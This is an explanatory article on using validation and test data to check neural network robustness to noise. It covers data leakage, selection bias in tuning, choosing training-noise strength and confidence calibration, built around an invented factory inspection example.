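# Validation and Held-Out Test Data as a Check on Neural Network Robustness to Noise

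## Held-out data and the kinds of noise a network meets

A neural network classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one of a fixed list of classes. Its developers usually estimate its error rate by running it on held-out data, which are examples they kept out of its training. A low error rate on these data suggests that the network has learned something that carries over to new examples. Much more caution is needed in concluding that the network will also cope with noise, such as grain in a photograph or typing errors in a sentence.

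The network computes its answer from the input using many adjustable numbers, called weights. The weights start out random, so the first answers are worthless. The developers supply training examples, each with a label giving the right answer. A training program runs the network on a small batch of examples, computes a number (the loss) that grows with the distance between outputs and labels, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After many passes through the examples, called epochs, the developers stop training and fix the weights. The trained network is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$ and returns an answer $f(x)$, which is correct if it equals the right answer $y$.

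The running example is a hypothetical factory that wants a network to sort its parts into sound and defective ones. The factory photographs 5,000 parts 10 times each, and inspectors label every part. The developers keep all 10 photographs of a part in the same set. They put 4,000 parts (40,000 photographs) in the training set and 500 parts (5,000 photographs) in each of the two held-out sets, one for validation and one for testing. The finished network misclassifies 200 of the 5,000 test photographs, an error rate of 4%.

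### What the three sets are for

The training program sets the weights from the training set, but developers have to decide how many layers the network has, how far each step moves the weights and how many epochs to train for. The factory's developers might train twenty variants and keep the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the validation photographs.

The winner's validation score is then a poor estimate of how it will do on new parts, because a variant that beats nineteen others was probably somewhat lucky with those 500 parts. The textbook *Deep Learning with Python* treats this kind of choosing as a form of learning, because every decision based on validation results lets a little information about the validation set into the model. One decision does hardly any harm, but after many rounds the model performs artificially well on the validation examples. A separate test set is therefore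 needed, and it should play no part in any choice. The University of Edinburgh's *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models* likewise states that "We should not evaluate many alternatives on the test set."

The EU's AI Act makes the same distinctions. Under the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, training data are used to fit the system's learnable parameters, validation data to evaluate the trained system and tune its other parameters and its learning process, and testing data to evaluate the system independently before it goes on the market.

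The names for held-out data sets are less settled than their roles. The US Food and Drug Administration prefers "tuning data" to "validation data" because "validation" already has another meaning in its regulations, as its *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary* explains. Some authors swap "validation" and "test". In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built a noise benchmark, meant purely for testing, from the *validation* images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Judging a score therefore requires knowing what the developers decided using the examples it was measured on, whatever the set is called.

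"Calibrating on the validation set" also has two meanings. Some people use it to mean choosing settings, as *Deep Learning with Python* does with "model calibration" when it recommends a separate validation set. The FDA glossary uses the word in its statistical sense, which is adjusting predicted probabilities until they match observed frequencies. For example, if a model gives each of 100 patients a 20% probability of breast cancer, about 20 should turn out to have it. Changing the settings produces a different network with different answers, while correcting confidence can leave every answer the same and change only the probabilities. From here on, "tuning" means choosing a model or its settings by validation results, and "calibrating" means only correcting confidence.

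### What held-out error was designed to detect

A network with enough weights can memorize its training examples. *Deep Learning with Python* demonstrates this with MNIST, a standard dataset with 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. After the labels are shuffled, a picture of a 4 may be labeled 9, and the images have no relation to their labels. A small network trained on this data still lowers its training loss easily, but its validation loss does not improve and its validation accuracy stays around 10%, about the same as guessing at random among ten digits.

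This is pure overfitting. A network overfits when it fits the noise in its training data, the accidents of those particular examples, along with the pattern that new examples share. If one defective part in the invented factory has a thumbprint on it, the network can lower its training loss by learning the thumbprint. This doesn't help it classify the 500 test parts, which it has never seen, so overfitting shows up in the test error but not in the training error. Validation error usually falls at first, then rises while training error keeps falling. Developers often stop training near the point where validation error is lowest.

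The practice of holding out data developed in response to this problem. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls splitting data into training and test sets the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. Researchers can do anything with the training set, and they rank the models by their performance on the test set.

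A held-out score can include the effect of input noise only to the extent that the held-out inputs contain that noise. A second demonstration in the textbook appends 784 values of random noise to the 784 pixel values of each MNIST image and, for comparison, appends 784 zeros to each image in a second copy of the data. Both copies contain the same information about the digits, but the network trained with the random values is about one percentage point less accurate on validation data because it has learned chance correlations between the noise and the labels. The validation score reflects this loss of accuracy because the validation images came from the same enlarged data and contained the same kind of random values.

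The factory's test photographs contain only the slight grain the camera produced on the days they were taken. If the lamps over the line grow dim and the grain gets worse, the 4% does not measure how the network will perform, however carefully the developers kept the test set apart. Even a network that has not overfitted, with the same error on training and test photographs, may fail badly on grainier ones.

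### Where noise enters

The word "noise" covers disturbances in quite different places, and a test that exposes one of them can miss the others entirely.

In the factory's case, the concern is noise in the inputs the network receives in use. Hendrycks and Dietterich list physical causes of noise in photographs. Gaussian noise, a small random shift in every pixel, can appear in low light. Shot noise comes from the discrete nature of light, and impulse noise, which looks like scattered grains of salt and pepper, can come from bit errors. They also list blur from a moving camera, frost on the lens and image compression artefacts. In speech recognition, noise can come from street sounds, background chatter and wind.

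Labels can be noisy too. *Deep Learning with Python* shows MNIST digits with plainly wrong labels and describes ambiguous cases, such as a banana that one person would call ripe and another unripe. An inspector in the factory who passes a cracked part as sound adds a wrong label. The network can learn something false from such an error in the training set, and an error in the test set distorts the score.

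Noise can also arise inside the network. Ordinary digital chips store weights almost perfectly, but some low-power analogue chips store them as the conductances of memory devices, where circuit noise, manufacturing variation and component drift disturb them. In *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026) measured how much noisy weights can matter. They trained ResNet-18, a common image network, on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and then added random Gaussian noise to the weights, scaled to the largest weight in each filter (a group of weights that work together).

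| Strength of the weight noise | Accuracy on held-out images |
|---|---|
| 0 | 79.31% |
| 0.02 | 77.24% |
| 0.03 | 71.95% |
| 0.05 | 56.21% |
| 0.07 | 47.09% |

The images and labels were the same in every row. If developers test a network on a digital computer and then ship it on an analogue chip, their test result corresponds to the top row, but their customers may get the performance shown in one of the lower rows. These figures are for a network trained without weight noise, and the paper is largely about training methods that reduce the drop in performance.

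The score also depends on chance. The factory wants to know the error rate over all the photographs that its line will ever produce, but it has only 5,000 photographs of 500 parts. Another 500 parts might have given 170 errors or 230. A confidence interval expresses how much such a score can vary. According to *Deep Learning with Python*, one rough sign that a set is too small is that the measured performance changes a lot when the data are reshuffled and split again. In *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, Levene and Harris (2026) used only 1,000 of the 10,000 MNIST test images for their noise experiments, so they also computed the noise-free performance on all 10,000 and found no statistically significant difference.

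Adding noise on purpose introduces another source of chance, since each draw of the noise gives a slightly different score. Jacobson and colleagues averaged over 10 draws of the weight noise and over 3 networks that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the random parts of training. At a noise strength of 0.03, the standard deviation was 3.05 percentage points between draws and 1.06 points between training runs. With a single draw and a single network, a difference of two or three points at that strength would be hard to tell from chance.

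### Clean error, noisy error and stability

Three probabilities describe what can happen when there is noise in the inputs. Let $(x, y)$ be an input and its right answer, drawn at random from the population of interest, and let $\varepsilon$ be noise drawn from a stated distribution, such as a Gaussian with a given standard deviation.

$$\text{clean error} = P(f(x) \neq y)$$

$$\text{noisy error} = P(f(x+\varepsilon) \neq y)$$

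$$\text{stability} = P(f(x+\varepsilon) = f(x))$$

"Clean" means that nobody has added noise to the input, though the photograph may already have some grain. The definition of noisy error also assumes that noise does not change the correct answer. This assumption is reasonable in the factory because a cracked part stays cracked however bad its photograph is, although heavy enough grain may hide the crack from any observer. Because $\varepsilon$ is random, both noisy quantities are averages. Worst-case noise, which an adversary chooses to do the most harm, needs a separate definition.

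The literature uses "robustness" for both noisy error and stability, which causes a lot of confusion. The FDA's glossary defines it as the ability to maintain a level of performance under circumstances that include noisy data, so it concerns correct answers. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) defines it as stability under changes that preserve the meaning of the input. Hendrycks and Dietterich distinguish "corruption robustness", which compares the answer on the altered input with the truth, from "perturbation robustness", which compares it with the network's answer on the original. To estimate perturbation robustness for noise, they take a clean image and a series of noisy copies and count how often the answer on a copy differs from the answer on the clean image. The share of copies on which it differs is the flip probability, which equals one minus the stability.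 Levene and Harris make the same two comparisons for networks that output a number, using squared differences instead of counts.

A network can be perfectly stable and still be wrong. The extreme case is a network that gives the same output for every input, which *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning* (2023) describes as "perfectly robust yet useless". If the factory's network called every part sound, grain would never change its answer, and every defective part would be shipped. With nine sound parts in ten, its clean error would still be only 10%. A less extreme network could sort most parts correctly but always miss one type of hairline crack, in both clean and grainy photographs.

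A network's stability under noise only loosely determines its error on noisy data. In the invented example, the network classifies 4,800 test photographs correctly and 200 wrongly. Suppose added noise changes its answer on 500 of the 5,000, so its stability is 90%. With only two classes, each change makes either a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right, so the error on the noisy photographs depends on how many of those 500 answers were right before the noise was added.

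| Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers repaired | Errors under noise | Noisy error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 700 | 14% |
| 480 | 20 | 660 | 13.2% |
| 300 | 200 | 300 | 6% |

In the middle row the noise changes right and wrong answers at the same rate, one in ten. That case has a simple formula. Write $A$ for the accuracy on clean inputs, $A^*$ for the stability and $\tilde{A}$ for the accuracy under noise. An answer under noise is right if it was right and stayed, or if it was wrong and changed, so

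$$\tilde{A} = A A^* + (1-A)(1-A^*), \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad \tilde{A} - A = (1-2A)(1-A^*).$$

With $A = 0.96$ and $A^* = 0.90$, accuracy falls by 0.092, from 96% to 86.8%, which agrees with the table. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) gives the same relation for the size of this drop, and concludes from it that when stability is below one half, a network with higher clean accuracy has lower accuracy under noise. More training does not help in that case, because the noise overturns most of the extra right answers.

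Real noise is unlikely to affect the network's right and wrong answers equally. The network probably makes most of its errors on photographs near the border between sound and defective, where a little grain also most easily changes the answer. This would move the outcome from the middle row towards the bottom one, but the factory can find out how far only by adding the noise and counting errors against the labels. Stability is easier to measure because it needs no labels, so the factory could compute it on any photograph from the line, but it would never reveal the hairline cracks that the network always overlooks.

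## Splitting the data and choosing a model on the validation set

The factory's developers kept all ten photographs of a part in the same set. If they had instead put a random 80% of the 50,000 photographs into the training set, the chance that a test photograph had none of the nine other photographs of its part in the training set would have been about $0.2^9$, or one in two million. The network could then do well on nearly every test photograph by recognizing the part's scratches and stains from training, without having learned what a defect looks like. When information about held-out examples reaches the model before anyone scores it, this is called leakage.

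Developers can prevent most leakage by preparing the data in this order:

1. Find the independent unit, such as the part, the patient, the speaker or the day.
2. Assign whole units at random to the training, validation and test sets.
3. Look for near-duplicates that ended up in different sets, and remove them.
4. Only then make noisy copies, separately within each set.

### Finding the independent unit

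The unit for splitting the data is whatever will be new when the network is in use. The factory's network will be used on new parts, so the unit is the part. A day can also be the right unit. If the grain depends on how the lamps and camera were set that morning, photographs from the same day will have similar noise, and the developers should hold out whole days.

The right split depends on the task as well as the data. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (Swelam, Küken et al., 2026) distinguishes recognizing a class in new subjects from recognizing a known subject again. A network that identifies hand movements has to work on new people, so no person may appear on both sides of the split. If the network must instead tell which of five people made the movement, all five must be in the training data, and the test needs recordings from a new session.

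Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, measured how much the wrong unit can matter. An MRI scan is a stack of two-dimensional slices. They trained networks to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people, splitting the data either by person or by slice, so that slices of one brain fell on both sides. They also repeated the experiment after giving every person a random label. These are the test accuracies of one of their networks, a ResNet-18:

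| Data | Split by person | Split by slice |
|---|---|---|
| 200 people | 68.87% | 98.96% |
| 34 people | 57.49% | 98.96% |
| 200 people, random labels | 50.80% | 93.74% |

Random labels contain no information about the disease, so a sound test should give about 50% accuracy. The 93.74% comes entirely from matching slices to people. Yagis and colleagues add that their networks overfitted heavily even when they split the data by person, and that reducing the overfitting might have narrowed the gap.

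Noise can help identify a person. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* (Young, Gates and colleagues, 2025) lists scanner-specific noise patterns, along with head position and motion, among the signatures that networks memorize.

Detecting faulty bearings from their vibrations is the closest real counterpart to the invented factory. In earlier studies, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 40% and 60% when researchers switched to splitting the data by bearing. But splitting by bearing also leaves fewer different bearings to train on, which could lower accuracy even if the earlier split had no leakage. Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, therefore kept the trained model fixed and changed only the test set.

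They also built a toy example in which leakage leads to the wrong choice of model. Each simulated sample had three features with weak information about faults and 48 features that each marked one bearing. The three fault features alone allow an accuracy of at most 90.30%. With leakage, meaning that the test samples came from bearings in the training data, logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) exceeded this limit and beat a small decision tree. On new bearings, the tree was better whenever the training data contained four or more bearings.

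Splitting by unit does not help if the noise predicts the label. Vieira and colleagues warn of datasets in which every recording of a fault contains interference that the healthy recordings lack. If the factory had photographed all its defective parts on one dim evening, grain would be correlated with the label "defective" in all three sets. The network could score very well on the test set and then reject sound parts once the lighting dimmed.

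### Near-duplicates and noisy copies

Errors or gaps in the records make a split by part less reliable. A part photographed twice under two serial numbers counts as two parts, and photographs collected from the web have no serial numbers. Developers should therefore search for near-duplicates after splitting.

Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, looked for test images that duplicated training images in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Jacobson and colleagues used CIFAR-100 to study noisy weights. Barz and Denzler trained a small network and used its internal features to find the most similar training image for each test image. A person then inspected the pairs, starting with the most similar, and stopped after 20 pairs in a row were clearly different. In CIFAR-10, 3.3% of test images had duplicates, compared with 10% in CIFAR-100. Most were the same shot with changes to the colour,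 position or scale. A ResNet-110 misclassified 26.1% of the whole CIFAR-100 test set, but only 2.9% of the test images that had a duplicate in training. Its error on the test set rose to 29.2% after Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicates with new images.

Duplicates can only hide errors that the network would otherwise make, so they matter less when the network is accurate. If 8% of test images are duplicates and the network would get 7% of those wrong if it had not seen them before, the duplicates lower the measured error by at most 0.56 percentage points. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) found a similar effect. It used a stricter criterion (the same object in the same pose) and counted about 800 near-duplicates among the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. These near-duplicates changed accuracy by only about 0.6 points. The ranking of the networks also hardly changed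 in Barz and Denzler's study, unlike in the toy bearings example.

Newer collections still have this problem. Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025), in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, found overlapping images in all seven popular image datasets they examined, at rates of up to 10%. They compared images using features from CLIP, a network trained on images with captions, and counted a pair as a leak if its similarity was at least 0.95. In their trial, this threshold caught every unaltered copy but only 16% of the copies they had altered by flipping, rotating, cropping, recolouring or adding noise. The low figure is partly due to their choosing the threshold to avoid false alarms, but it shows that a search of this kind can easily miss noisy copies.

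Developers often train a network on altered copies of their examples, a practice called data augmentation, so that it learns to ignore the alterations. It is much safer to keep every copy on the same side of the split as its original. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021) warns against making the copies before splitting, since the test set may then consist mostly of variants of training examples. *Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage* (2022) points out that versions of an image on opposite sides of the split share both their structure and their noise properties.

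Suppose the factory's developers make one grainy copy of each photograph and then shuffle all 100,000 images before splitting them. For 80% of the test images, the other version is in the training set. The network can classify a grainy test photograph correctly because it resembles the clean original from training, so the noisy error is low. The developers would read this as robustness to grain, when the network may have none. This leakage is worse for a noise test than for an ordinary one because it lowers the noisy error, which the test is supposed to measure.

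*Leakage-Free Multimodal Depression Screening* measured a related leak using MixUp, a form of augmentation that blends two examples into a new one. The macro-F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms, averaged over the classes) was 27 to 33 percentage points higher when one of the two examples could come from the test set than when both came from the training data. The two conditions did not produce exactly the same number of blended examples, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large difference.

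A leak between the training and validation sets may do less damage. Ameen, Badary and colleagues (2023), in *Which data subset should be augmented for deep learning?*, compared 11 ways of adding flipped and rotated copies to photographs of bladder tissue. Making the copies before setting aside the test set inflated the results. Making them after that step but before separating the training and validation sets inflated the validation accuracy, yet the resulting networks did best on the test set, and the validation set was still good enough for deciding when to stop training. The study used only one dataset and added no noise. A leaky validation set would be a poor guide to how much training noise to use, since it would favour whichever network had memorized the most.

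### How common leakage is

Young and colleagues reviewed 44 studies that used deep learning to diagnose Alzheimer's disease. They rated 6 at high risk of leakage, 11 as unclear and 27 at low risk. The high-risk studies reported accuracies of 95% to 99%, while the low-risk studies reported 66% to 90%. The share rated high risk fell from 66.7% in 2016–2019 to 9.5% in 2022–2023, but the earlier figure is based on only three studies. A larger 2026 review, *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?*, rated 85 of 91 studies at low risk.

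Other fields look worse. Vieira and colleagues checked 18 papers from 2025 on bearing faults. Eight had split the data at random, nine had split it by operating condition, such as load, and one gave no details. None reported a split by bearing, and most of the accuracies were above 98%. In dentistry, *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs* found that only 4 of 16 publications confirmed splitting by patient.

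Swelam and colleagues traced the origins of all 128 datasets in the UCR archive, the standard benchmark for classifying time series such as heartbeats and engine recordings. In 41 of them, the test set is not independent of the training set. Of these, 17 have identical series in both sets, and 24 have a split that handles series from the same source wrongly for the task. The true number may be higher, because 65 datasets lack the information needed to check their sources. Researchers who use a dataset's ready-made split inherit any such faults.

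Some forms of leakage hardly matter. Textbooks warn against scaling the inputs with a mean and range computed from all the data, because the held-out examples then influence the preprocessing. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, ran controlled leaks on 2,047 tabular datasets and measured the change in AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Such preprocessing leaks raised the AUC by less than 0.005. Duplicated rows could raise it by more than 0.07 in extreme settings, with the largest increases in models able to memorize individual examples. Roth did not test images or text, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to networks like the factory's.

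### Tuning step by step

Once the data is split, the developers first tune the number of epochs. After each epoch they compute the error on the validation set and save the weights if it is the lowest so far. They stop after a fixed number of epochs without improvement and go back to the saved weights, a method called early stopping. Ameen and colleagues stopped after five epochs without improvement, or after 50 epochs in total. Stopping at the first epoch without improvement would be hasty because validation error fluctuates. In the factory, a change of 0.1 percentage points is only five photographs.

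Next comes the search over the other settings, which may include the strength of any noise added in training. Write $\lambda$ for one combination of settings and $f_\lambda$ for the network that results from training with it. The developers train one network per combination and choose

$$\lambda^* = \arg\min_{\lambda}\; \hat{E}_{\text{val}}(f_\lambda),$$

where $\hat{E}_{\text{val}}$ is the error on the validation set. They can try every combination on a grid or draw combinations at random, which usually finds good settings with fewer training runs. They should write down how many combinations they tried, since nobody can judge the winning score without that number.

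Many classifiers also have a decision threshold. The factory's network outputs a score between 0 and 1 for "defective", and the developers decide how high it must be before the line rejects a part. In this invented example, one in ten parts is defective, so the validation set has 500 photographs of defective parts and 4,500 of sound ones. In the last column of this table, accepting a defective part costs ten times as much as rejecting a sound one.

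| Threshold | Defective passed | Sound rejected | Total errors | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 120 | 75 | 195 (3.9%) | 1,275 |
| 0.3 | 60 | 180 | 240 (4.8%) | 780 |

The lower threshold produces more mistakes but is still the better choice for this factory. Vieira and colleagues recommend the ROC curve, which plots the share of faults caught against the share of false alarms at every possible threshold. The area under this curve (AUC) lets developers compare networks before they choose a threshold.

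A threshold that misses 12% of defective parts in clean photographs may miss far more in grainy ones if the grain hides cracks and so lowers the parts' scores. A factory that expects grain should choose the threshold on grainy validation photographs.

This method requires enough data to set some aside. If the factory had only 60 parts, a validation set of six would be nearly useless. Cross-validation uses the data more fully. The developers divide the parts into, say, five groups called folds and train five networks, each on all but a different fold. They then score each network on the fold left out of its training and average the five scores, so every part is used for validation once. As before, all photographs of a part belong in one fold, and the developers make noisy copies only after forming the folds.

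The average overstates performance if the same folds were also used to choose the settings. Nested cross-validation, which Yagis and colleagues used, avoids this by repeating the whole search inside each outer round, using only the data not set aside for testing in that round. With 20 combinations of settings, five inner folds and five outer folds, this takes $5 \times (20 \times 5 + 1) = 505$ training runs. The result estimates the performance of the whole procedure of searching and training, and the five outer rounds may well choose different settings.

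The uncertainty of a cross-validated score is also hard to estimate, because the five networks share most of their training data. Fleuret's lecture notes, *Proper evaluation protocols*, cite a proof that no estimator of the variance is unbiased for all distributions. Roth found that the usual 95% confidence intervals covered the true value only 55% of the time.

### Why the winner's validation score is too good

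Imagine that the factory's developers train 50 networks and that, unknown to them, every one has a true clean error of exactly 4%. The validation scores will still differ. If the 5,000 photographs were independent, the standard error of each score would be

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{0.04 \times 0.96}{5000}} \approx 0.0028,$$

or about 0.28 percentage points. Some networks will score 3.7% and others 4.3%, and the developers will keep the lowest. The lowest of 50 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.25 standard deviations below the mean, which is about 0.62 points here. The winner appears to have an error of about 3.4%, but on new parts it will make 4% errors like all the others.

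This bonus grows slowly with the number of candidates. It would be 0.43 points for 10 networks and 0.76 for 200. It shrinks with the square root of the size of the validation set, so four times as many photographs would halve it. However, the ten photographs of each part are not independent. If the network always got all ten right or all ten wrong, the validation set would be only as informative as 500 independent photographs, and the standard error would be 0.88 points.

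The calculation also assumes that the networks' errors are independent of each other, which is unrealistic because all 50 face the same photographs. If the validation set happens to contain many hard parts, every score gets worse together, and this shared luck gives no network an advantage over the rest. Only the luck in which networks differ can make one of them win. If the scores of any two networks have correlation $\rho$, the expected bonus for the best of $k$ networks is

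$$c_k\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho},$$

where $c_k$ is the number of standard deviations from before, 2.25 for $k = 50$. Suppose any two of the factory's networks make 200 mistakes each and have 150 of them in common. The correlation is then about 0.74, and the bonus falls from 0.62 to about 0.32 points. The shared luck still makes the winner's score uncertain, but it pushes the score up as often as down.

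In practice candidates also differ in quality, so the winner is usually both better and luckier than average. Fleuret trained a network on MNIST 100 times, changing only the random initial weights. The worst run had an error of 1.3%, the median 1.0% and the best 0.82%. If he used the standard 10,000 test images, the standard error at an error rate of 1% is about 0.1 percentage points. In that case, 100 equally good networks with independent errors would spread over roughly the same range. Reporting only the best run would make the error look almost a fifth lower than the median, and that difference might be mostly luck.

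Roth measured the effect across many datasets. Reporting the best of ten random seeds raised the AUC by 0.045 on average, and choosing among models by their test performance raised it by 0.040. Using the test data for early stopping added only 0.008, perhaps because networks from neighbouring epochs are so similar. The gain from choosing seeds disappeared at around 5,000 examples. Choosing among models still gave a small gain at 100,000 examples, which Roth attributes to real differences between the algorithms.

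The network chosen on the validation set needs a score on the separate test set, though that score also becomes less reliable if the developers keep going back to the test set. More validation data or a fresh test set will not correct for wrong labels, and a network that repeats the inspectors' mistakes can score better because of them.

### Choosing the strength of training noise

A more serious danger for robustness is that the developers choose by the wrong number. A common way to make a network tolerate noise is to add fresh random noise to each training photograph every time the network processes it, while leaving the label as it is. The strength of this noise is a setting like any other. Too little leaves the network fragile, and too much may drown out the fine cracks it needs to detect. Suppose the factory tries three strengths and gets these invented validation results:

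| Training noise | Clean error | Noisy error | Error if 10% of photographs are noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 3.9% | 22% | 5.71% |
| Medium | 4.0% | 9% | 4.50% |
| Heavy | 4.4% | 7% | 4.66% |

Developers who look only at clean error will choose light noise. Its clean error is 0.1 points lower than that of medium noise, a difference of five photographs out of 5,000, which is well within chance. Its noisy error is 13 points higher. Developers could not see this in the clean validation scores or in the results from a clean test set, which would again show an error of about 4% for the chosen network.

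A better target reflects the mixture of photographs that the factory expects. If a share $q$ of them will be noisy, the expected error is

$$(1-q) \times \text{clean error} + q \times \text{noisy error}.$$

The last column of the table uses $q = 0.1$, and medium noise does best there. The factory doesn't need to know $q$ precisely, because on these figures light noise is best only if fewer than 0.8% of photographs are noisy, and heavy noise only if more than about 17% are. The difference of 0.16 points between medium and heavy noise could be due to chance, so if very dim days are a concern, the factory could reasonably choose heavy noise. Light noise is more than a point worse than either.

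To apply this target, the developers need a noisy copy of the validation set. Its noise should match what the camera produces on bad days, in both type and strength. They should test all candidates on the same noisy photographs, so that chance affects the candidates more equally and the comparison is more precise. Several draws of the noise are again better than one. The developers can use the same mixture for early stopping and for setting the threshold.

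The winner's noisy validation error underestimates its true error for the same reason its clean error does, and the gap can be larger. At a noisy error of 9%, the standard error is about 0.40 percentage points, so the best of 50 equally good networks with independent errors would look 0.91 points better than it is. The score also covers only the noise that the developers tuned for. To learn how the network handles noise they did not foresee, they have to keep whole kinds of noise out of tuning.

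## Calibrating the network's confidence, and what noise does to it

The factory's network outputs a probability with each answer, such as 97% for "sound". The factory would like to accept high-confidence answers and have an inspector check the other parts. That works only if answers with 97% confidence are right about 97% of the time.

Write $c(x)$ for the confidence, the probability that the network assigns to its own answer $f(x)$. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a network perfectly calibrated if

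$$P(f(x) = y \mid c(x) = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

The probability on the left refers to a particular population of inputs, so a network can meet this condition on clean photographs and fail it badly on grainy ones.

### Measuring calibration

Nobody can check every value of $p$ with a finite number of examples, so developers group held-out examples into bins by confidence. For each bin $B_m$ they compute the average confidence, $\text{conf}(B_m)$, and the share of right answers, $\text{acc}(B_m)$. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. A perfectly calibrated network has all its points on the diagonal, and an overconfident one has points below it. The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into a single number, the average gap weighted by the number of examples in each bin:

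$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

In this invented example, the factory's network makes 200 errors on the 5,000 validation photographs. Its confidence is never below 0.5, because it chooses between two classes with a decision threshold of 0.5.

| Confidence | Photographs | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Contribution to ECE (points) |
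|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.7 | 100 | 60% | 54% | 6 | 0.12 |
| 0.7–0.9 | 200 | 80% | 70% | 10 | 0.40 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 4,700 | 99% | 98% | 1 | 0.94 |

The ECE is 1.46 percentage points. Most of it comes from the top bin, which contains 94% of the photographs, although the gap in the middle bin is ten times as large. The factory's inspector will mostly see parts from the lower two bins, so the developers should look at the diagram as well as the ECE.

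The ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Suppose half of the 200 photographs in the middle bin have an average confidence of 75% and an accuracy of 80%, while the other half have an average confidence of 85% and an accuracy of 60%. Splitting the bin raises the ECE to 1.66 points, because the two gaps have opposite signs and partly cancelled when the photographs shared a bin. Very small bins can instead exaggerate miscalibration. In a bin of ten answers with a confidence of 80%, chance alone produces an average gap of about 10 points even if the network is perfectly calibrated.

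*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) describes a family of networks in which the more accurate ones had either a higher or a lower ECE, depending on the number of bins. The studies below used between 10 and 100 bins, so it is safer to compare their figures only within a study.

A low ECE does not show that the confidence is useful. If nine parts in ten are sound, a network that calls every part sound with 90% confidence has an ECE of zero, but its confidence does not help identify the defective parts. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) make this point in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, so they also report the log loss and the Brier score (the squared difference between the probabilities and the right answer). Both measures have their best expected value when the network outputs the true probabilities.

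### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues found that modern networks were more accurate than older ones but also more overconfident. On CIFAR-100, a 5-layer network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy, while a 110-layer ResNet's average confidence was well above its accuracy. Training probably contributes to this, because once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can lower the loss further by raising the network's confidence. In one of their training runs, the error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the log loss on the same images got worse.

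The remedy they recommend is temperature scaling. A classifier first computes a raw score $z_k$ for each class and then converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the raw scores by one positive number $T$ before the conversion:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

For a network with three classes and raw scores of 4, 1 and 0, the top class gets a probability of $e^4/(e^4+e^1+e^0) = 54.6/58.3 = 0.94$ at $T = 1$, which leaves the scores unchanged. At $T = 2$ it gets $e^2/(e^2+e^{0.5}+e^0) = 7.39/10.04 = 0.74$. The first class ranks first both times, because dividing the scores by a positive number never changes their order. Temperature scaling therefore leaves accuracy unchanged on both clean and noisy inputs. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that no other linear adjustment of the raw scores has this property.

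Suppose the factory rejects every part whose probability of being defective is above 0.3. Setting $T = 2$ changes a probability of 0.3 to 0.40, so the developers must also raise the threshold to 0.40 to keep rejecting the same parts.

To choose $T$, developers keep the weights fixed and minimise the log loss on the validation set. The log loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network assigned to the right answer. In the example with scores 4, 1 and 0, moving from $T = 1$ to $T = 2$ adds 0.24 to the loss if the first class is right and subtracts 1.26 if the second class is right. If all inputs had these scores and the second class was right whenever the first was wrong, $T = 2$ would give a lower average loss than $T = 1$ once more than 16% of the answers were wrong.

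The minimum is easy to find because, as Mattei and Loureiro show, there is only one as long as the validation set contains at least one error. If it contains none, the loss keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero, and the network ends up nearly 100% confident in every prediction. This usually happens because the validation set is too small, and a simple precaution is to forbid values of $T$ below 1.

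Guo and colleagues say developers can use the same validation set for tuning and calibrating. Calibrating fits only one number, $T$, which is unlikely to overfit 5,000 photographs. However, a network chosen after a long search looks more accurate on the validation photographs than it really is, so a $T$ fitted on them will probably be slightly too low. Developers with enough data can avoid this by calibrating on separate photographs.

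### Why a clean temperature fails under noise

As Guo and colleagues state, temperature scaling assumes that the training, validation and test data all come from the same distribution. Added noise violates this assumption.

If noise changes the raw scores in the example from 4, 1 and 0 to 1, 4 and 0, the answer becomes wrong but the confidence stays the same. If noise instead changes the scores to 2, 1.5 and 0, the confidence at $T = 1$ drops from 0.94 to 0.57, which is a clear warning. Real noise has both effects, and average confidence usually falls, but more slowly than accuracy.

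In the factory, calibrating on clean photographs might bring both average confidence and accuracy to 96%. If grain then lowers accuracy to 91% but average confidence only to 95%, the ECE on the grainy photographs is at least 4 points, whichever bins the developers choose, because ECE is never smaller than the difference between average confidence and overall accuracy.

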